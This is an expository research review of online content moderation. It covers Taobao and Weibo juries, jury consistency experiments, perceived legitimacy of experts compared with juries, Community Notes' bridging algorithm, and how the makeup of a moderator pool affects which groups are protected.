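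The bias was stronger in close cases. It also grew when jurors had recently seen their own side lose cases they thought it should have won, so telling jurors the results may make them more partisan. The bias shrank with experience. Among jurors who had never judged a case, the gap between buyers and sellers was as large as 23 percentage points, and it was 95% smaller among those with the sample's median experience. The researchers found the same pattern when they followed the same jurors over time, so biased jurors giving up sooner doesn't fully explain it.

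Individual bias rarely changes the outcome, because most disputes aren't close enough for a few percentage points to matter. Kwan's simulations suggest that it did so in at most 2% of cases, though that could still be about 12,000 of the disputes in the sample.

A larger jury mainly cancels out random errors, so it does little to correct a bias that many jurors share. In a hypothetical dispute, each juror who is a buyer might have a 50% chance of siding with the seller, and each juror who is a seller a 54% chance. Under the seven-vote rule, an all-buyer jury would then find for the seller 50% of the time and an all-seller jury 62% of the time. Under the 16-vote rule, the all-seller jury would do so 67% of the time.

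Larger juries help in more lopsided cases. Overall, though, going from seven votes to 16 reduced the number of affected outcomes by only 4% to 17% in the simulations, and cases could take twice as long. Kwan's team say the reduction was small because experienced jurors respond fastest, so the later votes come disproportionately from beginners, who are the most biased. Recruiting many new jurors could worsen the bias for the same reason.

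A better remedy was to match cases to jurors' experience. The software uses the first few votes to estimate how close a dispute is, then sends close disputes to experienced jurors and clear-cut ones to beginners. In the simulations, this reduced the effect of bias by at least 40%, and beginners got practice on cases where their mistakes would do little harm.

A platform that moderates speech can copy the method but might not get the same results. Being a buyer is a weaker identity than belonging to a religion or political party, and most sellers also buy things. Kwan and colleagues cite earlier research that found no sign that judges' ethnic bias faded with experience.

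### Juries on Weibo, Meituan and Douyin

From 2012, Weibo, a Chinese microblogging site, used juries of users to judge some reported posts. The company could also judge a report itself, dismiss it or ignore it. Jurors had 24 hours to vote independently and give a reason. Regular jurors had to be active adult users with a verified identity, an account more than 180 days old, over 100 posts and more than 50 followers. Weibo accepted them in order of application. *Unveiling Strategic Governance and User Dynamics in Weibo’s Community-driven Content Moderation System* (Zhao and Hu, 2025) studied 11 million of the site's public cases from 2012 to 2021.

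Weibo divided the work roughly as the arguments for users and experts would suggest. Ordinary users judged insults, harassment and plagiarism, and verified specialists judged misinformation and appeals. But Weibo gave the specialists very little misinformation to judge. They decided 315 cases, while the company's staff ruled on or dismissed about 237,500. Zhao and Hu think the company avoided disputed facts because checking them could be politically risky. The specialists also heard appeals, but reversed the verdict in only 1.4% of 25,489 cases. They didn't always agree with each other. Votes were close in 11% of the misinformation cases, compared with 4% of the verbal abuse cases that went to ordinary users. (The cases were different, so this isn't a fair test of the two groups.)

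In total, 76,131 people served as jurors, and 84.5% of their votes favoured the user who reported the post. This could mean that jurors approved whatever reports they were given, or that Weibo sent them easy cases. There is some evidence for both. Weibo was more likely to send a post to a jury if more people had reported it, so jurors often saw posts that several users had already objected to. Jurors also put in less effort over time. Zhao and Hu scored each written reason by how rare it was, assuming that a unique sentence takes more thought than a stock phrase. The scores fell over time in every group of recruits, and later recruits started with lower scores. The most common reason was the single word "Decide", which appeared more than 1.2 million times.

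Zhao and Hu suspect that Weibo used the votes partly as public endorsement for decisions that might otherwise have caused resentment. Under the original rules, the company promised to obey its juries. The system stopped operating in 2014, as the government tightened its control of the internet. When Weibo revived it in 2021, the rules required the committee to accept the company's "unified management and instructions", and the experts became advisers. Juries now have hundreds of members, and the reporting side still usually wins by a large margin.

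When a restaurant owner contests a bad review on the food delivery app Meituan, a jury decides whether it should appear on the restaurant's page. Sixth Tone's *Eat, Click, Judge* reports that more than 6 million people have registered, most of them university students. Jurors need a verified account and a purchase in the past three months, and must work through five mock cases. A majority decides if more than 11 people vote, while Meituan settles ties and cases with fewer than 11 votes. Xianyu, a second-hand marketplace, uses juries of 17.

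Some Meituan users complain that jurors vote for whichever side is funnier or more polite. One juror told Sixth Tone that she often felt she was guessing what the majority would say, and noted that couriers, who are at the centre of many disputes, have no chance to give their side. Some jurors treat the cases mainly as entertainment. They may still judge well, but they will prefer amusing cases to the dull ones that make up most moderation.

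The video app Douyin also has juries. *Digital Jurors* (2025), based on interviews with 15 jurors from Douyin and Weibo, describes a system in which users vote on moderation cases without seeing each other's votes.

### Reconvening the same jury in secret

A jury that would decide a similar case differently next week isn't much use as a guide to what users can post. Consistency is difficult to test, because people who meet again will remember their first decision and may repeat it. Hu, Whiting and Bernstein (2021), in *Can Online Juries Make Consistent, Repeatable Decisions?*, changed the pseudonyms that participants saw in an online chat, so that the same people could deliberate on a similar case without realising they had worked together before.

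Groups that discussed a case were as consistent as individuals, although earlier research suggested they would be erratic because whoever happens to speak first can sway the rest. These groups agreed with their earlier decisions about 63% of the time, compared with about 46% when the researchers pooled the votes of people who hadn't discussed the case. The experiment had 1,403 participants and 259 trials, according to JD Supra, a legal publishing site.

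Discussion made groups more consistent partly because it strengthened the majority's initial view. For example, suppose five jurors vote 3–2 to remove a post, and each independently has a one in five chance of changing sides on a similar post.

| | Chance of the same decision next time |
|---|---|
| One juror | 80% |
| Five jurors split 3–2, votes pooled | 65% |
| Five jurors who all agree after discussion | 94% |

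The pooled verdict is less reliable than any individual juror, because one juror changing sides can reverse a 3–2 vote. If discussion persuades the two dissenters, and they hold their new view as firmly as the others, three jurors must change their minds to reverse the decision. The jury is then much more consistent, but it may not know anything more about the post, and if the dissenters were right, it will consistently reach the wrong verdict.

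### What modelled juries leave out

A jury of modelled jurors pools predictions of what people would say on their own, without any discussion. This seems similar to the arrangement that did worst in Hu's experiment.

The low figure for pooled votes doesn't directly apply to modelled juries, though. Much of the inconsistency in human votes comes from people changing their minds, but a trained model always gives the same comment the same score. Taking the median of 100 juries also removes most of the random variation from jury selection. A modelled jury can still classify two very similar comments differently if one scores just above the cutoff and the other just below.

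The software's count of dissenting juries also shows how close a case is, which discussion can hide. Suppose that 48 out of 100 juries would have ruled the other way. If discussion only strengthened each jury's initial majority, the count would stay the same, but many of the juries would become unanimous, and anyone who watched just one of those would think the case was clear.

Discussion also lets jurors share knowledge, which a modelled jury can't do. A juror who knows that a community has reclaimed a slur can explain this to the other eleven, some of whom may change their votes. The modelled versions of those eleven will still react like people who haven't heard the explanation. Kumar's raters had no chance to discuss comments before labelling them, but a builder could let raters do so and train on the answers they give afterwards.

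### Expert panels, juries and algorithms

Pan's team, which included Zhang, who had helped design the digital jury, expected people to see juries as more legitimate than experts. They showed each of 93 American Facebook users four real, contested posts involving hate speech, incitement or misinformation. They chose at random whether each post had stayed up, and whether the decision supposedly came from a paid contractor, an algorithm, an expert panel or a jury of users. Participants then answered five questions, including whether the decision-maker was trustworthy and whether Facebook should keep using it. The researchers combined the answers into a score with a 20-point range.

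Expert panels scored 1.7 points higher than juries and 1.8 higher than algorithms. The scores for juries and algorithms were too close to separate. Agreement with the decision mattered far more than who made it. Going from complete disagreement to complete agreement raised the score by about 7.4 points, and even one step on the five-point agreement scale raised it by slightly more than the gap between experts and juries.

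Participants' explanations also weakened the case for juries. Three in ten worried that jurors would impose their own opinions, and about a quarter thought that choosing people at random didn't vet them well enough. Few participants mentioned independence from Facebook, supposedly one of the main advantages of a jury. A quarter praised the experts' training, although the survey gave very little information about who the experts were, and one participant asked, "What are the experts experts in?" Half the participants considered algorithms the most impartial of the four, but about a third considered them the least trustworthy.

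The study was small, and its participants were better educated than the American public, which may have favoured the experts. Participants also got only a brief description of each process, and a user who pictures three strangers clicking buttons will react differently from one who pictures thirty people going through the evidence.

### How to make a jury more acceptable

Martel and colleagues surveyed 3,000 Americans, matched to the national population. Each respondent rated 20 imaginary decision-makers judging whether content on a platform such as Facebook was "harmfully misleading". The researchers varied who the members were, how many there were, whether they had passed a test of news knowledge and reasoning, and whether they discussed the content. Respondents had to suppose that they disagreed with the decision.

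All the expert panels had three members. Average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, included the following:

| Who decides | Rating |
|---|---|
| Subject experts, with discussion | 4.3 |
| 30 people representing the nation, tested, with discussion | 4.2 |
| 30 people balanced by party, tested, with discussion | 4.2 |
| Subject experts, no discussion | 4.2 |
| Professional fact-checkers, no discussion | 4.1 |
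| Journalists, no discussion | 3.7 |
| 3 people balanced by party, no test or discussion | 3.6 |
| 3 people representing the nation, no test or discussion | 3.4 |
| 3 users of the platform, no test or discussion | 3.2 |
| A computer algorithm | 3.0 |
| The head of the company | 2.8 |
| A coin flip | 2.8 |

Experts easily outperformed the basic juries, but those juries had only three members, who can hardly represent a nation. Taobao never uses fewer than seven. Lay juries with 30 members, a knowledge test and discussion did as well as subject experts who didn't confer. Increasing the jury from 30 to 3,000 made no further difference, so platforms could avoid the expense of larger juries.

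When respondents chose between two options, they picked the best version of the representative jury 68% of the time and subject experts who discussed the content 66% of the time, a difference too small to mean much.

Republicans trusted experts less than Democrats did, but they still preferred subject experts to a basic jury. They also rated juries higher when the members had passed the test. Martel's team therefore suggest that Republicans object to who the experts are more than to expertise itself. Republicans rated the best lay juries above the best expert panels, Democrats rated them below, and independents rated the two about equally. A platform whose users lean Republican may therefore need a different panel from one whose users lean Democratic.

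The low score for juries of platform users is some evidence against the argument that users know their community's norms. It doesn't refute that argument, because the survey asked about misleading content on a site with no single community. Members of a small forum might well prefer their own regulars to a national sample, especially for deciding what counts as rude.

Respondents rated algorithms poorly, but they saw only the phrase "computer algorithm" and weren't told whose judgements it had learned from. Martel's team suggest that experts or well-qualified juries could set the standard for training and checking a classifier, which might give it some of their legitimacy. That is a reasonable hope, but the survey didn't test it. People might rate a classifier trained on a jury's labels like a jury, like an algorithm or somewhere in between.

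### Accepting a decision that went the other way

Political scientists use the term "losers' consent" for how willing people are to accept a result that went against them. A moderation system needs this more than it needs the winners' approval. Neither survey measures it very directly, because Martel's respondents imagined a disagreement without seeing a post, and Pan's were bystanders to decisions about other people's posts. Someone who has just had a post they cared about removed, or whose harasser is still online, has much more at stake than either group did.

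Pan's results suggest that such people will be hard to win over. If disagreement can lower a decision-maker's score by 7.4 points, replacing a jury with experts makes up less than a quarter of that loss. Martel's ratings are a little more encouraging. The best panels scored just above the middle of the scale even when respondents assumed the decision was wrong.

In Kwan's data on real Taobao disputes, fewer than 100 of more than 600,000 cases were marked as having gone to appeal. Many losers may have accepted the result, but others may not have known they could appeal or may have thought a small refund wasn't worth the effort. Sellers kept complaining about the juries in public, so there can be a good deal of resentment even when few people appeal.

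In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) asked 181 participants to vote on three workplace policies, such as a $30 minimum wage, and each time told all of them that the group had decided against them. Before seeing the result, about half explored a display of where other participants stood, with recordings of people describing the experiences behind their views. About half had also talked about their own lives and opinions in a 45-minute interview with an AI system.

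The display raised trust in the process by 0.71 standard deviations and understanding of the decision by 0.77. Its effect on willingness to abide by the result was smaller and less certain (0.34). It didn't measurably change people's views on the policies, so they seem to have trusted the process more while still disagreeing with the outcome. The interview made people feel more heard but had little effect on their trust. Among people who had been interviewed, the display raised trust by only about 0.2 standard deviations. Perhaps people who have spent 45 minutes explaining their views are more upset when the decision doesn't reflect them.

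This suggests that when a platform removes a post, it could show the user how the votes split and let a few jurors or experts explain their reasons, instead of citing a rule number. Weibo published its jurors' votes and reasons, but a user looking for an explanation would often have found only "Decide." The effect might also be smaller than in the study, because losing a vote on the minimum wage is much less personal than having strangers call your post hateful.

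A process can gain trust without deserving it. Fulay's team chose which profiles each participant saw so that the group would appear to be against them, and participants who explored those profiles trusted the decision more. Pan's participants gave expert panels more credit for decisions that the researchers had assigned at random. The experiments needed these deceptions, but a platform could use the same methods to win acceptance for verdicts that no jury or expert had considered.

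## Weighting raters by agreement across opposed groups

Juries and expert panels need someone to decide who may serve. In Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X (formerly Twitter), any user who meets X's activity requirements can rate notes. X acts on a note only when raters who usually disagree with each other approve it. Researchers call this rule bridging.

On X, contributors write short notes on posts they consider misleading, and other contributors rate the notes. X displays a note under the post if enough contributors with different points of view find it helpful. Everyone sees the note but the post stays up, so a wrong verdict does less damage than it would under shared removal. X began testing the system in 2021 under the name Birdwatch. Stewart, Greenwold and Marselo (2025) report in *Community Notes* that Meta's version also uses bridging.

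### The case for letting anyone rate

In Asterisk's *The Making of Community Notes*, the system's makers explain that many people didn't want a technology or media company to decide what was misleading, and that people learn little from a label they think is biased. Meta gives a similar reason on its policy page, *Community Notes*, saying that the community decides what gets written and rated.

R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes* describes agreement between opponents as a signal of quality and neutrality. If two people who rarely agree both find a correction helpful, party loyalty probably isn't the reason.

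Bridging also makes it harder for a group to prevail just because it is larger. On Taobao, where four in five jurors were buyers, a bridging rule could in principle have identified which jurors tended to side with buyers and kept their numbers from deciding close cases.

Some people still have more say than others. Raters choose whether to take part, and Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) found in *Two Fault Lines* that the busiest tenth of raters cast 61.5% of the ratings. X also decides how to identify opposing camps and how much agreement to require.

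### How the scoring model works

A rating counts as 1 for "Helpful", 0.5 for "Somewhat Helpful" and 0 for "Not Helpful". The model predicts the rating that rater *u* will give note *n*:

predicted rating = μ + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

Here μ is a general average, *i*ᵤ is the rater's leniency and *i*ₙ is the note's own quality. The last term is the match between the rater's position *f*ᵤ and the note's position *f*ₙ on a learned axis. It raises the prediction when the two positions are on the same side of zero and lowers it when they are on opposite sides.

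The software receives no information about anyone's politics. It adjusts all these numbers until its predictions fit the real ratings as closely as possible, and raters who judge the same notes alike end up close together. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) explains that the model calculates a note's quality by subtracting the average, the leniency and the match from each rating, then averaging what remains. Only this quality term counts towards whether the note is displayed.

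Suppose two camps of raters have positions −1 and +1, all raters are equally lenient, and the general average is 0.2. Ten people rate each of two notes.

| | Note loved by one camp | Note moderately liked by both |
|---|---|---|
| "Helpful" ratings from the −1 camp | 9 out of 9 | 4 out of 5 |
| "Helpful" ratings from the +1 camp | 0 out of 1 | 4 out of 5 |
| Overall share of "Helpful" ratings | 90% | 80% |
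| Note's position | −0.5 | 0 |
| Note's quality | 0.3 | 0.6 |

For the first note, the match adds 0.5 to the predicted ratings for the −1 camp and subtracts 0.5 from those for the +1 camp. Subtracting the general average and the match from an admirer's rating gives 1 − 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.3, and from the lone opponent's rating, 0 − 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.3. Both calculations give 0.3, so the nine admirers can't raise the note's quality by outnumbering the opponent. The second note appeals equally to both camps, so its quality is its average rating minus the general average, or 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

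*Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) and *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) both give the display threshold as 0.40, so only the second note passes. Under the majority rule that X used until 2022, a note needed "Helpful" ratings from 84% of its raters, so X would have displayed only the first note.

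If only the −1 camp had rated the first note, we couldn't tell from the ratings alone whether the raters who liked it did so for its quality or its politics. The model applies penalties that pull every estimate towards zero. The penalty on quality is five times the penalty on position, so the model attributes most one-sided praise to position. Ten "Helpful" ratings from the −1 camp and none from the other would give a quality of only about 0.13.

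Passing 0.40 in this core model is no longer enough. Andreou and Sirivianos list other parts of the system, including separate models for topics and groups of users, minimum numbers of helpful ratings, and a requirement that the note's position be within 0.5 of the centre.

### The switch from majority rule to bridging

X replaced majority rule with bridging on 28 February 2022. Bertani and colleagues asked whether the change altered how people rate, as well as which notes appear. They compared English-language notes from the eight months before the switch with notes from the seven months after it, 8,805 in total. They reported 4,367 contributors by adding the 2,196 from before the switch to the 2,171 from after it, so anyone active in both periods counts twice.

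When the researchers estimated the contributors' positions, they found two clusters in both periods, but the clusters were less distinct after the switch. They then looked for the same change in a network of who had rated whose notes up or down. They searched for the division into two groups with the fewest exceptions, meaning negative ties within a group or positive ties between groups. The network's alignment is

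1 − (exceptions found / exceptions expected if the positive and negative ties were shuffled).

Alignment fell from 0.740 to 0.649, while the share of negative ties rose from 32% to 39%. Contributors became harsher towards each other, but they divided less consistently into two camps.

Bertani's team suggest that new contributors gave more "Not Helpful" ratings because these were an easy way to earn the right to write notes. The timing doesn't fit this explanation well, because the scheme that rewards raters for matching the final outcome began in September 2022, the last month of the data, according to Alimohammadi and colleagues. The scheme may also push minority raters to conform.

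The evidence that notes became more helpful is weak. The researchers picked 80 notes from each period at random, whether or not X would have displayed them, and had ten outside evaluators judge each one. A note's score was the percentage who found it helpful minus the percentage who didn't. The average score rose from 15.5 to 28.8, meaning about 64% of judgements were favourable, up from 58%. Neither this rise (p = 0.155) nor the change in the model's own quality term was statistically significant. Because the sample ignored whether notes would have been displayed, the test compares what people wrote in the two periods and can't show whether bridging selects better notes than majority rule.

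Bertani's team also applied both rules to the notes from both periods. Fewer notes received a verdict of "Helpful" or "Not Helpful" under bridging, although their share grew in the months after the switch.

A before-and-after comparison can show that ratings changed around the time of the new rule, but not that the rule caused the change, because no group of contributors kept using the old rule. The number of raters, before filtering, also more than doubled, from 6,155 to 12,813. Russia invaded Ukraine four days before the switch, which gave people new topics to disagree about.

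The researchers found that newcomers can't account for the whole change. When they limited the later network to people who had been active in the earlier period, alignment fell even further, to 0.620. X had also put a banner on the rating screen explaining that majority rule no longer applied, so contributors had a reason to behave differently. But the clusters faded gradually, which is consistent with both a slow adjustment to the rule and a slow change in what people were posting about.

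### Notes that never reach a verdict

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, analysed the 1.9 million notes that contributors had written by March 2025. Of those that called a post misleading, 12.0% reached "Helpful", 2.8% reached "Not Helpful" and 85.2% had no verdict. X displayed 39% of the notes about scams, but only 6.9% of those about the 2024 US election, compared with 14.7% of all notes in the same weeks. Election notes were also displayed less often than average in Britain, France and Germany.

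*Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* (DiResta, 2026) describes a rumour that spread after the June 2026 primary that Spencer Pratt, a conservative candidate, had received none of 24,000 newly counted votes. In fact, Pratt had gained more votes than either of his two main rivals, but the Associated Press's automated feed had updated some candidates' totals 60 seconds before his. Contributors wrote 60 notes on posts with about 25 million views, and 51 of the notes corrected the claim. X displayed none of them. Nearly all had plenty of ratings, but the raters were deadlocked.

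Defenders of bridging can reply that the same rule held back eight notes that supported the rumour. They can also argue that people would stop trusting the notes if either camp could correct the other without its agreement. *The trust consensus paradox*, an analysis of more than a year of data by the think tank ISD, found that people across the political spectrum appear to trust the notes. DiResta supports the system as a complement to professional fact-checking, and finds that it works very well on scams and AI-generated images, where no party has a stake.

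Some notes stall only because too few people rate them. Notes in Greek script get a median of 19 ratings, about half the overall figure, and X displays 7.8% of them, compared with 10.9% of all notes. When Andreou and Sirivianos adjusted for the number of ratings, the gap disappeared. Goyal and colleagues propose giving more weight to raters whose scores, after the model removes the effect of ideology, track the estimated quality of notes. On heavily rated notes, their method needed 26% to 40% fewer ratings to match the current model's accuracy. That would speed up many verdicts, but it probably wouldn't break a deadlock like the one in Los Angeles.

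Leaving a post without a verdict can also affect how accurate it seems. Andreou and Sirivianos cite an experiment in which warnings on some false headlines made those without warnings seem more accurate.

### Groups that the axis misses

The model fits the axis that best explains all the ratings, so a small group has little influence on its direction. Suppose that 50 people from each camp, including three members of a religious minority, rate a note about that minority. All six members reject the note as a slander, while the other 94 raters find it helpful, so each camp's average rating is 0.94. With the same general average as before, the note's quality is 0.74, and X displays it because the majority outvotes the six, just as it would without bridging.

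The axis can also miss much larger divisions. Andreou and Sirivianos refitted the model with two axes instead of one, using 212.9 million ratings. The first axis roughly matched the divide between left and right. They interpret the second as trust in institutions, because notes about COVID and Ukraine lay furthest out on it. They then compared notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided left from right. X had displayed 71.5% of those nearest the centre of the second axis and 11.7% of those furthest from it.

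Goyal's team defend the single axis on the grounds that one dimension explains over 83% of the variation in votes in the US Congress, and that a typical rater scores fewer than 1% of notes, so a second axis might only fit noise. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the existing axis captured the main political divide in all 13 countries they studied.

But the second axis helped to predict new ratings, which noise wouldn't do. It reduced the error by 6% on ratings that Andreou and Sirivianos had kept out of the training data, while a third axis reduced it by only 0.3%. A second axis fitted to shuffled ratings gave no improvement. This is good evidence that there is a second kind of disagreement, even if "trust in institutions" turns out to be the wrong name for it.

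Adding the axis wouldn't be enough to display the missing notes, because their quality was low in the two-axis model too. X would have to change the rule for which notes it displays. Requiring agreement across both divisions would result in fewer displayed notes than now, while accepting agreement across either would result in more.

### Agreement and accuracy

In Los Angeles, the raters couldn't agree about a matter of public record. Two opposed groups can also share a false belief and approve a note that repeats it.

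The defenders' best reply is independent research, cited by Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, in which displayed notes largely agreed with expert fact-checkers. But Stewart and colleagues cite a 2024 report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, in which 74% of accurate notes on election misinformation never got enough agreement to be displayed. Readers therefore have some reason to trust a note they see, but a post without one may still be false.

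The objection is weaker for toxicity, because there is no public record to check and broad agreement may be as good a standard as any. But agreement across the two groups still does little to protect a minority that both are willing to insult.

### Training a classifier on bridging scores

A builder could use bridging to merge raters' labels. Each comment would get a quality term instead of a majority label, and the classifier would learn to predict that term from the text. Kumar's toxicity dataset roughly meets X's minimums of five ratings per item and ten per rater. But most of its raters scored only about 20 of more than 100,000 comments, so the estimates of their positions would be rough.

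The builder would also have to decide whether removing a comment or keeping it requires agreement from both groups. In the earlier example with ten raters, one of the seven in group A and all three in group B called a comment toxic. That comment stays up if removal requires both groups to object, but is removed if keeping it requires both groups to accept it. Community Notes has the obvious default of showing no note, but a site that moderates toxicity has to choose whether to keep disputed comments.

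Nobody is publicly known to have trained a toxicity classifier this way. The closest thing in use is a small model at X. According to X's documentation, it was trained on notes that had qualified for display at some point, to predict which ones would later lose that status. It relies mainly on the pattern of ratings, including how many came from each side of the axis. X holds back the notes it flags for up to three hours to collect more ratings, and the bridging algorithm still makes the final decision.

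*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) proposes instead that language models write notes alongside people, but that only people decide which notes are helpful. X already allows this. AI bots wrote 13 of the accurate notes on the Los Angeles rumour, and those notes stalled along with the rest.

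## Who is protected when the judges change

Like bridging, a panel that mirrors the population can fail a small minority. It gives each person an equal say but may not protect each group equally from comments that group finds toxic. Chen and Lee tested this by simulating moderation teams with different compositions, using ratings that Kumar's team had collected.

### Who wants comments removed

Kumar's raters scored each comment for toxicity and said either that it should stay up, that it should come down, or that it depended on the context. Chen and Lee used the answers of 16,221 people about 102,463 comments. They counted an answer as a vote to remove only if it clearly called for removal, as about 15% did. They compared how different groups answered about the same comment, adjusting for age, education and politics.

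Women's odds of wanting a comment removed were 1.19 times men's. Compared with White raters, the odds were 1.59 times as high for Black raters, 1.34 times for Asian raters and 1.20 times for Hispanic raters. The paper's text ranks Asian raters first, which appears to conflict with its regression table. Lesbian, gay and bisexual raters had 1.10 times the odds of other raters.

People don't always want to remove what they find toxic, though. Women rated the comments very slightly less toxic than men did, yet wanted more of them removed. LGB raters rated the same comments 0.28 points more toxic than other raters did, on the scale from 0 to 4. But among raters who gave a comment the same score, LGB raters had about two-thirds the odds of wanting it removed that other raters had.

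### Teams of twenty moderators

In each run, the simulation draws 20 raters to act as moderators, with a chosen share of women, for example. Each comment that someone on the team has rated goes to one team member, whose recorded answer decides whether it stays up. Chen and Lee then use each group's own toxicity ratings to calculate how much the removals lower the average toxicity. They ran the simulation 2,000 times for each mix of moderators.

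Moderation reduced the toxicity women perceived by 22.5% when men made up 10% of the moderator pool, but by only 12% when men made up 90%. Chen and Lee call this pattern in-group protection, meaning that adding moderators from a group mainly reduces the toxicity that group perceives. In pools with few LGB moderators, the reduction was about 10% for LGB users and 18% for other users. LGB users got the same reduction as others only when LGB moderators made up about 40% of the pool, although LGB people are about 6% of the US population.

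Chen and Lee also simulated four realistic pools. One matched the general population and another matched Reddit's moderators, about three-quarters of whom are men. The other two matched survey respondents with and without experience of moderating. Women got a reduction of 17.5% from the general-population pool and 12.1% from the Reddit pool. Men got 14.9% and 15.0%, so the additional male moderators barely helped them. Black users got the least protection of any racial group in all four pools, with reductions between 10.6% and 13.5%. LGB users got 9.3% to 11.4%, compared with 14% to 18% for everyone else.

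A representative pool was therefore better than the alternatives for most groups, but it didn't treat them equally.

### How majority voting weakens a small group

One moderator decided each comment in the main simulation. When five moderators decided by majority vote, LGB moderators had to make up about 70% of the pool for LGB users to be as well protected as other users. Black moderators had to make up about 60% for Black users to be as well protected as White users.

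Part of the reason is simple arithmetic. If a group forms a share *p* of the pool, its chance of holding at least three seats on a random panel of five is

10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵.

When *p* is 0.1, the group decides 10% of comments if moderators work alone, but controls 0.86% of panels.

A group can still win with help from others, so its influence also depends on what other people think. If everyone in the group wants a comment removed but only 10% of other people do, the group has little outside support.

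| Group's share of the pool | Chance that it holds a majority of five | Chance of removal by one moderator | Chance of removal by a majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9% | 19% | 5% |
| 40% | 32% | 46% | 43% |
| 70% | 84% | 73% | 87% |

Majority voting gives more power to whichever side of the pool is larger. The votes of a group that makes up 10% of the pool would matter far more if the other 90% were evenly split.

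In the simulations, letting any single moderator remove a comment widened the gap, even though a minority member no longer needed allies to do so. Across the four realistic pools, LGB users' protection was 4.2 to 6.4 percentage points below other users' under majority voting, and 7.6 to 15.6 points below when one vote out of five was enough. This is probably because people outside the group hold most of the seats, so they also cast most of the single votes that take comments down.

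### What the percentages leave out

The simulations measure the toxicity that remains, but not the harm to people whose comments are removed. A pool can therefore score well by removing borderline comments that many readers would want to keep, and women's demand for more removal appears as better protection. Removal can also harm the groups that moderation should help. Chen and Lee cite research in which both algorithms and users disproportionately flagged posts about people's own experiences of racism.

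Using percentages also makes some of the gaps look larger. Black raters scored the same comments 0.30 points higher than White raters on average. If White users start from an average of 0.95 and Black users from 1.25, an identical fall of 0.15 points is a 16% reduction for White users and a 12% reduction for Black users, which is close to the gap in the simulations. Black users would still read more comments that they find toxic, but their smaller percentage reduction doesn't by itself mean that moderators ignored their views.

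A more serious problem affects the smallest groups. Only 12% of the comments had a rating from a Hispanic person, and fewer than 1% had ratings from two. When a Hispanic moderator removes a comment in the simulation, the comment's "Hispanic" toxicity score is nearly always that moderator's own rating. Most people are more likely to remove what they find toxic, so the simulation could show in-group protection even if Hispanic raters agreed with each other no more than with anyone else.

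Chen and Lee's figures suggest that this matters. In the main simulation, Hispanic users' protection fell by more than 11 points, from 26.6% to about 15%, when experienced moderators or the Reddit pool replaced the general-population pool. In another version, software filled in missing votes, so the person deciding had usually not rated the comment, and protection fell by only 3 to 4 points. The results for women and men are more reliable because about half of the comments had ratings from at least three women.

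The filled-in votes contain errors. When Chen and Lee tested the software on real votes to remove or keep a comment, its ROC AUC was 0.84, compared with 0.74 for a model that used only the comment's text. On the comments that a group found most toxic, it initially showed only about half of the real difference between groups, and a correction raised this to between 69% and 81%. The thresholds of 60% and 70% under majority voting depend on the filled-in votes, so they are only rough guides for setting quotas.

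Finally, real moderators apply a platform's rules, and users can appeal, either of which might widen or narrow the gaps.

### Disagreement within a community

Giving a group more seats among the judges helps only if its members tend to judge alike, and a study of reclaimed slurs by Chance and colleagues suggests that they may not. Raters said twice whether software should report each post as hate speech, first supposing that the author belonged to their community and then that the author was an outsider. Many answers changed with the supposed author. Even when raters supposed the same kind of author, they agreed poorly, and for the n-word used by an outsider they agreed slightly less often than they would have by chance.

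In an interview, one trans participant explained that they didn't use the reclaimed f-word because they saw it as belonging mainly to cisgender gay men. A seat for "an LGBTQIA+ person" could go to a trans person or to a cisgender gay man. The study was too small to show how common each view is, but the classifier's decisions may depend heavily on which members of a community get the seats.

Members of a community may also want fewer removals than outsiders do. For *ModelCitizens*, three members of the targeted group and three outsiders rated each of 6,822 posts. The two sides disagreed on 27.5% of the posts, most often because outsiders saw harm where members didn't. This was especially common for posts about women, Jewish people and LGBTQ+ people. For posts about Asian people, outsiders more often missed harm that members recognised.

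These results seem to conflict with Chen and Lee's finding that most minority groups wanted more comments removed. But Chen and Lee used all kinds of comments, while these posts all concerned a particular group, and the raters judged whether each post would be toxic to that group. Additional LGB moderators could therefore remove more comments overall while leaving up more posts about LGB people.

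Training a classifier on members' labels also gave only a small advantage. That classifier labelled 75.2% of the 669 test posts correctly, compared with 74.9% for one trained on a majority vote of members and outsiders, a difference of two posts. Training on outsiders' labels alone gave 72.3%, so including members mattered more than excluding outsiders.

In *Are we chasing ghosts?*, Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026) took comments whose ratings form two separate peaks and tried to trace the peaks to groups of raters. In four datasets, including Kumar's, gender and race consistently explained part of the division. But for many of Kumar's comments, no possible grouping of the five raters explained all of it. This may be because there were so few raters. The problem disappeared in datasets with 70 or more raters per comment, although those conversations were also less divisive. They estimate that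 20 raters per comment are usually enough to tell whether groups explain the division. An operator could collect 20 ratings per comment for a sample of comments before deciding which groups need seats.

### Partisans who agree more than they think

Political balance is another common aim for panels. In *Illusory interparty disagreement*, Solomon, Hall and colleagues (2024) asked 3,357 Americans what they would do about hateful posts if they ran a platform. The researchers varied the group each post attacked, the severity of its language, and its author's party and position.

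Majorities would have removed posts against every group, from 60.4% for posts targeting Black people to 54.6% for posts targeting White people. Both Democrats and Republicans gave higher priority to posts against Black or Jewish people than to posts against White people, and both were more willing to remove more severe language. They differed mainly on anti-Palestinian speech, which only Democrats gave higher priority than anti-White speech. Yet the parties expected to disagree, and Democrats, for example, underestimated how often Republicans would remove posts against Black people.

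Partisans disagreed mostly about how much to remove. For most kinds of post, Democrats were 10 to 20 percentage points more likely to choose removal, so adding Democrats to a panel would lower the threshold for removal without greatly changing which posts are removed first. Muhumuza and colleagues found something similar in HateXplain, where 42.6% of disagreement was over whether a post was hateful or merely offensive.

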